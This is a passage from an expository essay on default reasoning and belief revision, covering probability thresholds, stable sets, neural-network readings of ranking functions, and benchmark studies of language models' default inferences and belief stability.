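The Or rule also fails. In an example with six equally likely cases, ψ is true in the first four. One piece of information is true in the first five cases, and another is true in the first four and the sixth. Given either one, ψ has probability 4/5 and the system concludes ψ. Given only that at least one of them is true, ψ has probability 4/6 and the system doesn't conclude it.

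Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox turns the failure of And into a contradiction. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing. The system therefore believes that each ticket will lose, but also that one of them will win. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't help, since a lottery with 1,000 tickets produces the same contradiction.

A threshold of 1 avoids the paradox, but if ψ is certain given φ, it remains certain given φ and anything else that had positive probability given φ. The system could never withdraw a conclusion after learning something it had considered possible, so its conclusions would hardly be defaults.

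### Probabilities arbitrarily close to 1

Ernest Adams's solution was to ask what happens as the probabilities approach 1. On his account, a default follows from a list of others if we can make its conditional probability as close to 1 as we like by making theirs close enough to 1.

The And rule passes this test. If b and c each fail with probability at most δ, the probability that at least one of them fails is at most 2δ, so 0.995 for each part is enough to guarantee 0.99 for the conjunction. Cautious Monotonicity also passes, because the probability that c fails given b is at most δ/(1 − δ). The six rules of Kraus and colleagues capture exactly the inferences that pass.

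On Adams's account, the lottery no longer produces a contradiction. If it is certain that exactly one of 100 tickets will win, their chances of winning must add up to 1, so they can't all have a probability of losing above 0.99. The account therefore rules out the full list "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on.

Ranking functions fit this approach well. We choose a small number ε, give each world a weight of ε raised to the power of its rank, and divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1. In the penguin ranking with ε = 0.01, the sparrow, bat and stone worlds have weight 1 before this division, the ostrich and ordinary penguin worlds 0.01, and the other three 0.0001. The probability that a bird flies is about 0.98, and so is the probability that a penguin doesn't fly. Both approach 1 as ε shrinks. The probability that a flightless bird is a penguin is one half for every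 ε, because the ostrich and ordinary penguin worlds have the same rank. In general, P(ψ | φ) approaches 1 exactly when κ(φ and ψ) < κ(φ and not ψ), so we can read ranks as orders of magnitude of improbability.

Deriving a ranking from an actual system's probabilities is difficult because the system has a single distribution, which does not determine ε. Suppose four worlds have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. We divide each probability by the largest one, round the result to the nearest power of ε, and use the exponent as the world's rank. With ε = 0.1, the ranks are 0, 0, 1 and 1, but with ε = 0.5 they are 0, 1, 3 and 4.

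### Distributions with large steps

A second repair keeps ordinary probabilities but considers only big-stepped distributions, in which each world is more probable than all the less probable worlds put together. The four worlds above satisfy this, since 0.6 is greater than 0.4, 0.25 is greater than 0.15, and 0.1 is greater than 0.05.

With such a distribution, the system can conclude ψ from φ whenever ψ is more likely than not given φ. The most probable world where φ is true always has more than half of φ's total probability, so ψ is more likely than not exactly when it is true in that world. The system's conclusions therefore follow a ranking in which more probable worlds are more plausible.

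But few distributions are like this. The probabilities have to shrink so fast that, with ten basic sentences and 1,024 worlds, the least probable world must have a probability below 1 in 10³⁰⁷. The ranking also can't contain ties, so the system always concludes that any given sentence is true or that it is false, and never leaves the question open.

Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, found a weaker condition for a more modest goal. They assume that every world has a positive probability and ask when some threshold below 1 gives a belief set that is closed under logical consequence and contains more than logical truths. They prove that this happens exactly when the distribution has at least one step. A step is a world whose probability exceeds the total probability of all strictly less probable worlds, of which there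 must be at least one.

The example has four worlds with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, and steps at the first two. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 each give a closed belief set. A threshold of 0.65 doesn't, because the system then believes that the actual world is the first or third, and that it is the first or fourth, but not that it is the first.

Even a good threshold may stop working after the system learns something. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the system learns that the second world isn't actual. The first world now has a probability of about 0.86, and the third and fourth have about 0.07 each. The system believes that the third world isn't actual and that the fourth isn't, because each claim has a probability of about 0.93. But it doesn't believe both claims together, because their conjunction has a probability of only about 0.86. One step is therefore enough for a closed belief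 set but not for a rational inference relation.

### Stable sets

In Hannes Leitgeb's proposal, a set of worlds is stable if its probability stays above the threshold t whatever the system learns, as long as what it learns doesn't rule out the whole set. The system believes whatever is true in every world of the smallest stable set. The proposal allows ties and works for any distribution, although it sometimes yields nothing useful.

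To check a set, we only need to consider the least favorable evidence that doesn't rule the set out, which is that the actual world is either outside the set or is its least probable member. The four worlds, w₁ to w₄, have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Set | Least probable member | Total outside the set | Probability after the worst news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6/1 = 0.6 |
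| w₁, w₂ | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 |
| w₁, w₂, w₃ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1/0.15 ≈ 0.667 |

With t = 0.5, the only stable sets are these three and the set of all four worlds. Stable sets always fit inside one another, so they form a system of spheres like Grove's. The spheres give w₁ rank 0, w₂ rank 1, w₃ rank 2 and w₄ rank 3. If we keep this ranking fixed, revising with it satisfies all the AGM postulates.

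The result depends on the threshold. With t = 0.61, w₁ alone is no longer stable, so w₁ and w₂ tie at rank 0. With t = 0.65, the first three worlds tie, and with t = 0.7, all four do. In the two-lamp example, with a threshold of 0.8, the only stable set is the set of all three possible states. The system then believes only that at least one lamp is on, so it satisfies the And rule by giving up both beliefs that caused the problem.

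Some distributions produce exactly the penguin ranking. One assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of the sparrow, bat and stone worlds, assigns 0.04 to each of the ostrich and ordinary penguin worlds, and divides the remaining 0.02 equally among the other three. With t = 0.5, the stable sets are the worlds at rank 0, those at ranks 0 and 1, and all eight.

A fair lottery produces no useful ranking. If a set leaves out at least one ticket, the worst news is that the winner is either a ticket outside the set or one particular ticket inside it. The set's probability is then at most one half. Only the set of all tickets is stable, so all tickets rank equally and the system doesn't conclude that any particular ticket will lose. That seems reasonable for a lottery, but large vocabularies can eliminate ordinary beliefs in the same way. Suppose we add the result of an unrelated fair coin toss to the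 description of the four worlds, which splits each into two equally probable halves. The worst news for w₁ rules out one of its halves, leaving 0.3 inside w₁ and 0.4 outside, so its probability falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The other two sets in the table also stop being stable, so adding the coin toss removes the whole ranking.

This is a serious problem for a language model, which can discuss any number of unrelated subjects. An observer would have to choose a small vocabulary for each question, and the ranking might exist only relative to that vocabulary.

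### Updating the probabilities first

A system can revise its beliefs using the ranking from stable sets, which is fixed before it learns anything. It can also condition its probabilities on the new information, discarding the worlds that conflict with it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Working out its beliefs afresh from these updated probabilities can give a different result.

*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* illustrates this with a ball drawn from an urn that contains four red balls, three green and three blue. With t = 0.5, only the set of all three colours is stable, so the initial ranking places them equally. If the system learns that the ball is red or blue, that ranking still allows either colour. But conditioning raises the probability of red to 4/7, which makes "red" stable, so a system that recomputes its beliefs from the new probabilities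 concludes that the ball isn't blue.

The system would conclude that the ball is not blue if it learned that the ball is green, and also if it learned that the ball is not green, but it doesn't conclude this now. This violates Or, although Rational Monotonicity still holds. One possible defense is that the conclusions describe what the system will believe after it actually learns something, not a plan it already knows about. If the system does know its plan, it is hard to see why it should wait to conclude that the ball is not blue.

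Kelly and Lin call a revision method "tracking" if it always gives the same beliefs as conditioning first and then applying the rule for belief. In *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, they prove that AGM revision can't track conditioning if the rule for belief meets some minimal conditions.

Suppose three worlds have probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, and that, when only two worlds remain, the system excludes the less probable one if the other is more than three times as probable. The system then treats the first and second worlds as tied, and the second and third as tied, but prefers the first to the third. A ranking can't produce this pattern, because ties in a ranking are transitive. The same problem arises with any cutoff greater than 1, for suitable ratios. A cutoff of 1 avoids it, but then the system forms beliefs even at odds of 51 to 49.

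The theorem applies to rules that have to work for every distribution, so a particular system's probabilities may still supply a ranking. If the ratio were 16:4:1, the same cutoff would give a ranking with no ties.

Kelly and Lin give up Rational Monotonicity instead. They have the system reject a world if another world that fits the information is more than q times as probable. Conditioning doesn't change the ratios between the remaining worlds, so the same partial order works before and after the system learns something, and the system's conclusions obey the six rules. In the 4:2:1 example with q = 3, the system initially rejects only the third world. If it then learns that the first isn't actual, which is consistent with what it had concluded, it no longer rejects the third.

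| Method | And | Or | Rational Monotonicity | Same result as conditioning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | no | no | no | yes |
| Fixed ranking from the initial stable sets | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stable sets worked out afresh | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Odds between worlds | yes | yes | no | yes |

Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, defend threshold belief, the first method in the table, against AGM. They object that the odds rule lets a system believe things it considers extremely improbable. For example, if one ticket out of 1,000 is four times as likely to win as each of the others, a system with q = 3 believes that this ticket will win, although its probability of winning is only 0.4 per cent.

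The main difference they find is that threshold belief satisfies AGM's Inclusion postulate but not Vacuity. It satisfies Inclusion because the probability of "if φ then ψ" is never lower than P(ψ | φ), so a system that would believe ψ after learning φ already believes "if φ then ψ". It violates Vacuity because new information can lower the probability of an old belief below the threshold without contradicting it, as it did with the two lamps.

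They accept this only up to a point. It would be strange for a system that believes b and believes c to learn b and conclude that c is false. This can happen if the system believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.6. Suppose lamps B and C each have a 0.6 probability of being on, and the probability that both are on is 0.2. If the system learns that B is on, the probability that C is off rises from 0.4 to two thirds, so the system now believes that C is off.

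To find which thresholds prevent this, consider the worst case, where b and c each have a probability of exactly t. Then P(c | b) is at least (2t − 1)/t. The system won't conclude that c is false if P(c | b) is greater than 1 − t. The lower bound guarantees this when t² + t − 1 > 0, which means t is above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio.

Leitgeb's later view, the Humean thesis, avoids the conflict with AGM by requiring only that a system's beliefs correspond to some stable set, not necessarily the smallest. AGM revision based on the stable sets then always produces beliefs that are stable under the updated probabilities. However, the threshold for belief may have to change when the system learns something, and it is hard to justify that change without already accepting AGM. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the demand for stability, denying that rational belief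 has to persist in anything like the way Leitgeb describes. The example of the lamps with probability 0.81 supports this criticism. If a system knows that one lamp is more likely to be off when the other is on, then learning that the second is on gives it a good reason to become less sure that the first is on.

### Stability scores for twelve language models

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turned Leitgeb's idea into a score. They tested 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All were released between February 2024 and March 2025, so they are much less capable than today's strongest systems.

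The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Some were true and some were false. Others, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", were about invented things, and a model should suspend judgment on these.

The researchers got probabilities from probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They didn't ask the models directly, because the answers vary with wording and context. They trained a probe to label statements as true, false or neither, calibrated its outputs on separate statements, and applied it to new ones. They counted a statement as a belief if its most probable label was "true", as a disbelief if it was "false", and as suspended judgment if it was "neither". The threshold for each model and domain was the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs in that domain.

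To estimate how probable a belief ψ was given another statement χ, they gave the model the sentence "Given χ, ψ" and applied a second probe, trained on similar sentences. Those sentences were labelled "neither" when χ was false and otherwise had the label of ψ. Among all the statements χ that the model doesn't disbelieve, the stability of ψ is the share for which the estimate stays above the threshold.

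The models' average scores had a median of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. In the typical model, a belief's own probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable or unstable across models, although the correlations were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31. The researchers note that this could be partly because the models were tested with the same statements and probing method.

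They then tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability scores, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the probability of the original answer changed more on average for the less stable beliefs.

The direction is fairly consistent, but the evidence for any one model is weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely positive in 11 of the 36 combinations, entirely negative in one, and included zero in the other 24. The measure of movement also counts increases in support for the original answer, so more movement doesn't necessarily mean that the model yielded.

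### From stability scores to a ranking

If a system's conclusions follow a ranking, Rational Monotonicity requires each of its beliefs to survive any statement the system doesn't disbelieve, so every belief would score 1. These models' lower averages don't rule out a ranking, because the estimates don't show what a model would conclude if it learned χ. Under the theory of conditionals that Dies and colleagues use to check for coherence, the probability that "Given χ, ψ" is true can't exceed the probability that ψ is true. The belief that sets the threshold would therefore always score 0, even in a perfectly coherent system.

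The models' beliefs may also conflict with each other. Dies and colleagues describe a model that believes Oslo is in Norway but also considers it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The model should give up the first belief if it learns that Oslo is in Sweden, so the resulting lower score would reflect its earlier failure to rule out Sweden. Leitgeb's own theory wouldn't include this test. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explains that the theory considers only information compatible with the whole belief set.

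Perfect scores wouldn't establish a ranking either, because the study adds only one statement at a time. For example, suppose that among twelve equally likely cases, lamp A is on without lamp B in four, B is on without A in four, and both are on in four. Lamp C is on in the first eight cases and in one of the last four. With a threshold of 0.6, the system believes that C is on, and still believes it after learning either that A is on or that B is on, since the probability is 5/8 each time. But if it learns that both are on, which a test with single statements wouldn't cover, the probability falls to 1/4 and it stops believing that C is on.

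More importantly, the score leaves out every statement the model disbelieves, and only the model's responses to those statements could show how it orders the worlds above rank 0. The study therefore provides no information about most of the ranking, even if all the model's beliefs are stable.

### Coherence in language models

We have assumed so far that a model's numbers come from one probability distribution. For each pair of statements, Dies and colleagues tested whether any single distribution could produce the probe's estimates for χ, for ψ and for "Given χ, ψ". In every combination of model and domain, at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs passed.

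Most estimates were close to coherent, however. Making them coherent typically required adjustments of 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words. Small errors can still matter for a ranking, because moving an estimate from just above a threshold to just below it changes a conclusion. In a second method, the researchers probed sentences of the form "χ and ψ" and found that reversing the two parts changed the estimated probabilities. Neither a probability distribution over worlds nor a ranking of them allows such a difference.

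Such incoherence is a fault only if norms of coherence apply to language models. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish something irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from something arational, such as a toaster, which isn't subject to the norms of rationality.

They argue that a model trained only to predict text is probably arational, even if its internal states represent the world. A false belief is defective, but the model's internal states are defective only if they lead to poor predictions of text. If people often write something false, a model that gives it a high probability is predicting well. It could also give high probabilities to two contradictory sentences because different people write each of them.

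Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, part of the function of the model's internal states is to get things right, and on this view they can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms apply to some language models but not others. They also propose a way to derive a model's degrees of belief from its next-word probabilities.

This argument is weakest where it moves from rewarding truthful answers to aiming at truth. Raters can reward only what seems true to them, so the training might equally produce states whose purpose is to satisfy raters. Dies and colleagues avoid the issue by using coherence as a reference point for measurement, without claiming that a model is supposed to be coherent. When they compared models before and after this kind of further training, the trained versions usually had more stable beliefs, but the size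 of the difference varied, and sometimes the trained version's beliefs were less stable.

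## Can a trained neural network be described by such rankings?

An observer can look for a ranking in a network's weights and in the activity of its units, instead of questioning the network or estimating its probabilities. Logicians have tried this since the early 1990s. They have shown that several restricted kinds of network can be interpreted as reasoning by default, but only one of these kinds stores a single ranking of worlds in its weights.

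### Networks that settle

In some neural networks, activity passes back and forth between the units until it stops changing. *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 1991) treats the pattern fed into such a network as a premise and reads the conclusions from the state the network settles into. The paper defines a schema as a pattern of activity that can be part of a larger pattern. The network infers ψ from φ if the state it reaches from φ includes the schema for ψ. The paper shows that this relation is nonmonotonic and satisfies some of the most fundamental postulates for nonmonotonic logics.

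Some rules need almost no extra assumptions. All the conclusions come from one settled state, so any two of them can be combined, as And requires. If we hold the input units fixed, the settled state includes the premise, so Reflexivity holds. Cut and Cautious Monotonicity need the further assumption that adding part of the settled state to the input does not make the network settle into a different state.

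Hannes Leitgeb's inhibition nets are simpler. Each node is on or off, and each link either switches on a node or blocks another link. Suppose the "bird" node switches on "flies", while the "penguin" node switches on "bird" and blocks the link from "bird" to "flies". Given "bird", the net switches on "flies", but given "penguin", it switches on "bird" without "flies". Leitgeb proved that classes of these nets correspond to systems of rules like those of Kraus and colleagues. Similar results hold for artificial neural networks if a pattern across many units, rather than a single unit, represents each sentence.

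No ranking describes this small net if we read an off node as the net drawing no conclusion. The net concludes "flies" from "bird" and doesn't conclude "not a penguin", but it drops "flies" when we add "penguin", which violates Rational Monotonicity.

Symmetric networks come much closer to a ranking. The connection between two units has the same weight in both directions, and the network's changes of state never raise a quantity called its energy. Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, introduced penalty logic, which attaches a penalty to each assumption. He reported that penalty logic can describe every symmetric network, and that each of its sentences translates into one. *Nonmonotonic logic and neural networks* reports a strict correspondence between Hopfield networks, the best-known symmetric kind, and Poole's method of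 default reasoning with a weight on each default.

The penguin defaults show how this works. Let p, b and f be units for "penguin", "bird" and "flies", each either 0 or 1. With a penalty of 1 for violating "birds fly" and 2 for violating either penguin rule, the total penalty is

E = b(1 − f) + 2p(1 − b) + 2pf.

When multiplied out, E contains no product of more than two units, so it can be the energy of a three-unit network. The weights are +1 between "bird" and "flies", +2 between "penguin" and "bird", and −2 between "penguin" and "flies", with a threshold of 1 on "bird" and 2 on "penguin". The energies of the eight states equal the ranks in Sauerwald and colleagues' version of the penguin ranking. If we hold "penguin" on, the state with the lowest energy is the ordinary penguin.

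The network may not reach that lowest state, though. Suppose we hold "bird" on and the network starts in the state for an ordinary penguin, which has energy 1. Switching "penguin" off leads to the ostrich state, which also has energy 1, and switching "flies" on leads to the flying penguin state, which has energy 2. If units switch only when this lowers the energy, the network stays where it is and concludes that the bird is a penguin, although the ranking supports the conclusion that it is not. So a network's weights can encode a ranking even if its answers sometimes depart from it, as with the program in the opening section that stores the ranks but sometimes reads the wrong row.

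### One ordering for each unit

Networks for tasks such as image recognition usually pass activity forward through layers instead of settling in this way. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) gave a logical description of these networks in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics for a deep neural network model*. They had earlier worked with Valentina Gliozzi on a similar account of self-organising maps, another kind of network.

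One method starts with a finite set of inputs, such as the images used to train and test the network, and treats each unit as a concept. An input belongs to the concept to the degree that it activates the unit, so the unit's activations rank the inputs from most to least typical. Each connection from a unit j to a unit k then becomes the default "typical k's are j's", with the same weight as the connection. A negative weight counts against the default.

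*On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (Giordano, 2021) illustrates weighted defaults with two birds, Reddy and Opus. Both have wings and feathers. Reddy is a bird to degree 1, is red, and flies. Opus is a bird to degree 0.8, is black to degree 0.8, and doesn't fly. For each animal, we multiply the weight of each default by the degree to which the animal has the property, and add up the results.

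| Concept | Weighted properties | Reddy | Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | flies +20, wings +50, feathers +50 | 120 | 100 |
| Penguin | bird +100, flies −70, black +50 | 30 | 120 |

Reddy is the more typical bird and Opus the more typical penguin. Each concept has its own ordering, and the two disagree.

The main theorem states that the recorded activations are a model of the list of weighted defaults if every activation function is increasing and takes values above 0 and no higher than 1. The sigmoid, a common S-shaped function, meets these conditions. Being a model means that each unit's activations rank the inputs in the same order as its weighted totals. The proof is short because the weighted total is the sum the unit computes before applying its activation function, and an increasing function preserves order. If the function never falls but is flat in places, an input that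 activates the unit more strongly still has a higher total, but inputs with different totals may activate it equally.

The theorem therefore mostly restates, in the language of defaults, what a unit does. As Giordano and Theseider Dupré point out, the list also doesn't fully characterize the original network, because it fits any network with the same weights, whichever increasing activation functions that network uses.

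The orderings also do not form a single ranking of worlds. There is one for each unit, and each orders inputs. Giordano and Theseider Dupré combine the orderings to answer questions about two concepts at once, such as what typical employed students are like. One input comes before another if it is more typical for some concept and at least as typical for all the rest. This gives a partial order, which guarantees the six rules but not Rational Monotonicity. Reddy and Opus, for example, are incomparable. A greyer penguin that scores 90 as a bird and 100 as a penguin would come after Opus but be incomparable to Reddy, so the three would form the pattern that broke Rational Monotonicity in the green bird example.

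The fuzzy version of the theory computes the degree to which an input belongs to a compound concept and orders the inputs by that degree, so it doesn't need a combined ordering. Giordano checked which rules hold if an input's degree for "A and B" is the smaller of its degrees for A and B, and its degree for "A or B" is the larger, as in the fuzzy logics of Zadeh and Gödel. Her list of rules has And in place of Cut, which is a standard substitution. Which rules hold depends on how we read "typical A's are C's".

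- If typical A's must be C's to degree 1, every rule on her list holds except Reflexivity. It fails because the most typical penguin available may be a penguin only to degree 0.9.
- If typical A's need only be C's to some degree above 0, every rule holds except Cautious Monotonicity.

As an example of the second failure, suppose the most typical penguin is a penguin to degree 1, swims, and is black to degree 0.1. Another animal is a penguin to degree 0.8, is black to degree 0.8, and doesn't swim. Typical penguins then swim and are black to some degree, but the second animal is the most typical black penguin, so typical black penguins don't swim. A weaker form of the rule, which requires typical penguins to be fully black, still holds. Rational Monotonicity also fails in the fuzzy theory.

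The approach avoids the drowning problem, in which System Z fails to conclude that penguins have wings. In Giordano's example, being a bird counts towards being a penguin, and having wings counts towards being a bird, so other things being equal, an animal with wings is a more typical penguin than one without.

The defaults also run in an unexpected direction, from "penguin" back to "bird", whereas the penguin unit computes a degree of penguinhood from signals about feathers and colour. "Typical penguins are birds" here means that the inputs that most strongly activate the penguin unit also activate the bird unit. The defaults describe a collection of inputs, not an observed inference by the network from "penguin" to "bird", so they differ from the relation φ |~ ψ.

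### Training as belief change

Aravanis describes how a network changes during training. His networks have inputs that are 0 or 1 and an output that a threshold turns into 0 or 1. If we treat each input as a basic sentence, a complete set of input values is a possible world. The belief set consists of the sentences true in every world for which the network outputs 1.

In one experiment, he trained a network to recognize whether at least two of three inputs are on. At first the network output 1 for all eight worlds, which corresponds to believing only logical truths. It then excluded the world where every input is off, then the world where only the third input is on, and finally the other two worlds with a single input on. Its final belief set contains exactly what follows from "at least two are on".

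His theorem covers training in which each step brings the belief set closer, in a strict sense, to its later forms, which in practice means that the output for any given world changes at most once. The whole course of such training can be written as a series of steps, each a lexicographic revision followed by a moderate contraction. A lexicographic revision ranks all the worlds that fit the new information ahead of the rest. In a moderate contraction, the system gives up a sentence φ by adding the most plausible worlds where φ is false to the worlds it considers possible, then ranks the other worlds where φ is false ahead of all the remaining worlds where φ is true.

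For the three-input network, every stage only rules out worlds. The revisions only add consistent information, and the contractions have no effect. A second example in the paper, with five worlds, uses both operations. Its network outputs 1 first for r₁ alone, then for r₄ and r₅, then for every world except r₁.

| World | Rank at the start | Rank after the revision | Rank after the contraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
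| r₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r₂, r₃ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| r₄, r₅ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first step revises by "r₄ or r₅", which moves those worlds to the bottom and keeps r₁ ahead of r₂ and r₃. The second step revises by "r₄ or r₅" again, which the system already believes, so the ranking stays the same. The system then gives up its belief that neither r₂ nor r₃ is actual. These two are tied, so both join the bottom level. At every stage, the network outputs 1 for exactly the worlds at rank 0.

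The condition that no output changes twice during training is demanding. Aravanis writes that it often holds in practice, though nothing guarantees it, and supports this with two small cases. Besides the three-input network, he trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 30 images of 100 black or white pixels each. Its accuracy on those images rose from 43 to 97 per cent, and he reports that the condition held. But 100 pixels allow more than 10³⁰ possible images, and checking 30 of them can't establish that the condition held for all of them. Networks in training also often learn an example, forget it and relearn it, which breaks the condition.

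### What the descriptions predict

Aravanis's proof constructs the sentences for each revision and contraction from the network's next belief set, so we have to know that belief set before we can describe the change. If the network in the five-world example had moved from r₁ to r₂ alone, a revision by "r₂" would have fitted just as well. Aravanis also cites an earlier theorem of his that needs no condition on training, because full-meet revision and contraction can reproduce any update. Since this kind of description fits every possible update, it can't predict which one the network will make.

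The account would become testable if the sentences came from the examples used in each training step, because the ranking would then imply how the network's output should change on images not used in that step. Aravanis leaves the exact relation between the training data and the sentences for further study.

Aravanis mentions that Schwind and co-authors built a learning system out of belief change. They used improvement operators, which make new information more plausible without always making the system accept it at once, so a single mislabelled example does less damage. On binary classification, their models performed competitively with standard machine-learning methods. This shows that a learner designed around belief change can work, but not that ordinary networks learn in the same way.

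The account with one ordering per unit covers somewhat more than a table of inputs and outputs, because it includes the hidden units. Giordano and Theseider Dupré suggest a test on a well-known network that learned family relationships: if the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", is the second person normally old too? "Old" here corresponds to hidden units whose meaning is known, which is unusual. But checking such a default against recorded activations only summarizes a larger table, one that includes the hidden units, and we still have to run the network for a new input.

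A logical derivation from the weights also covers inputs nobody has recorded. *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) allows only finitely many degrees of membership, takes the activation function into account, and uses a general-purpose solver to check properties of trained networks as a proof of concept. This seems to me the most useful result of the approach, though it doesn't recover a ranking of worlds.

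Both accounts also deal with networks that receive complete inputs. The network for handwritten digits receives every pixel and never has to fill in missing information, so it draws no default conclusions of the kind a ranking is meant to explain. An observer could take the top half of an image, search for the completion that most strongly activates the output for "1", and call the result a default conclusion, but the network itself might never do anything like that search.

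### What a language model would require

A language model receives incomplete information, such as "Tweety is a bird", and answers questions about what it hasn't been told. But extending these constructions to language models would be difficult. Many use activation functions that dip slightly below zero before they rise, so they don't meet the conditions of the theorem about weighted defaults. Their attention layers also multiply activations by one another, so the influence of one word on another depends on the rest of the text, which a default with a fixed weight can't represent.

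Single units in a language model often don't correspond to recognizable concepts either, so an observer would probably need probes or similar methods to find patterns of activity that stand for "bird" or "flies". Even then, ordering texts by how strongly they activate the "bird" pattern would not rank the situations they describe, because one text can fit several worlds, as "Tweety is a bird" fits four in the penguin example.

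An observer would need a way to derive a ranking of possible worlds from the model's activity, and would have to test that ranking on questions not used to find it. To support the claim that the model uses this ranking, the observer could then alter the activity to swap two worlds, such as the one where the bird is a sparrow and the one where it is an ostrich. If the claim is right, the model should stop concluding that a bird flies but still conclude that a penguin doesn't.

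## Do language models draw and revise conclusions as a ranking requires?

Language models answer questions from incomplete information and can change their answers when given more, so researchers can test their default conclusions directly. Most published tests score the answers against an answer key. A good score means the model is usually right, but a ranking of worlds requires only that the model's answers be consistent with one another.

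### Accuracy and conformity

If we swap "flies" and "doesn't fly" in every world of the penguin ranking, a model that follows the swapped ranking concludes that birds don't fly and penguins do. Both conclusions are wrong, but the model still satisfies Rational Monotonicity, the AGM postulates and the six rules of Kraus and colleagues, because none of these depends on which worlds are plausible.

A single mistake can rule out every ranking. Suppose a model answers as the penguin ranking requires, except that when it learns that Tweety is a bird and not a penguin, it concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. From "bird" alone it concludes both that Tweety flies and that Tweety isn't a penguin, so its wrong answer violates Cautious Monotonicity. This model could still score 99.9 per cent on a test of a thousand questions.

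A wrong answer therefore counts against a ranking only if no ranking could produce it alongside the model's other answers. If the information implies ψ and the model doesn't conclude ψ, that answer alone is enough to rule out every ranking. Otherwise we have to compare several answers. To apply Rational Monotonicity, for example, we need to know whether the model concludes ψ from φ, whether it concludes ψ from φ and χ together, and whether it concludes from φ that χ is false. Benchmarks usually leave out the last question.

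In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as the context grew longer. To measure consistency separately from accuracy, they wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. Larger size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also led to more logical failures.

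### Judging a single inference

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all at least two years old. A typical yes-or-no question gives the premises "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license", and asks whether we can defeasibly infer that Mary isn't an adult. The answer key comes from expert judgments in the literature, not from those of ordinary people.

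Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 per cent on 15 patterns that the researchers considered uncontroversial. Seven models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and three scored far below it. Replacing the nouns with invented ones such as "zarpies" barely changed the pattern of answers, which suggests that the models were responding more to the form of the argument than to facts about birds or dogs.

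The key and a ranking can disagree on one of the uncontroversial patterns. Its premises are that dogs are hairy, that dogs have four legs, and that Fido is a three-legged dog. According to the key, we can infer that Fido is hairy, and lexicographic closure gives the same result. System Z doesn't, because it ties the worlds where Fido is hairy with those where he isn't, just as it leaves open whether Jon, the short Swede, is blond. A model that followed System Z perfectly would answer no and be marked wrong. Kirkpatrick and Sterken mention earlier experiments in which people also often resisted default conclusions about individuals known to violate another default.

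Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, usually made the models less accurate. The 18 models that had scored above 75 per cent lost an average of 11.1 percentage points. Yi Chat 34B and two Llama 2 models lost between 33 and 42 points each, and without them the average loss is about 5.6 points. GPT-4 lost 12.6 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 0.3, while the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gained 17.4.

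Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers to find out why they were wrong. Some answers treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", some required deductive proof, and some rejected a default on the grounds that it wasn't true of enough cases. In others, each step of the reasoning was sensible but the final answer didn't match it.

The models also had trouble telling default inference from deduction. One pattern they were tested on infers "Tweety flies" from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". When asked whether we can infer the conclusion defeasibly, they were right 80.5 per cent of the time. When asked whether it follows deductively, they were right only 25.1 per cent of the time, because they still answered yes in about three quarters of cases. They answered yes about as often when "all birds" replaced "birds", which makes the conclusion follow deductively.

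This is a failure to classify inferences, and it doesn't show whether the models' own conclusions follow a ranking. A model that took "birds fly" to have no exceptions would face a contradiction on learning that Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly. But when the premises included this fact, in 87 per cent of cases the models correctly did not infer that Tweety flies.

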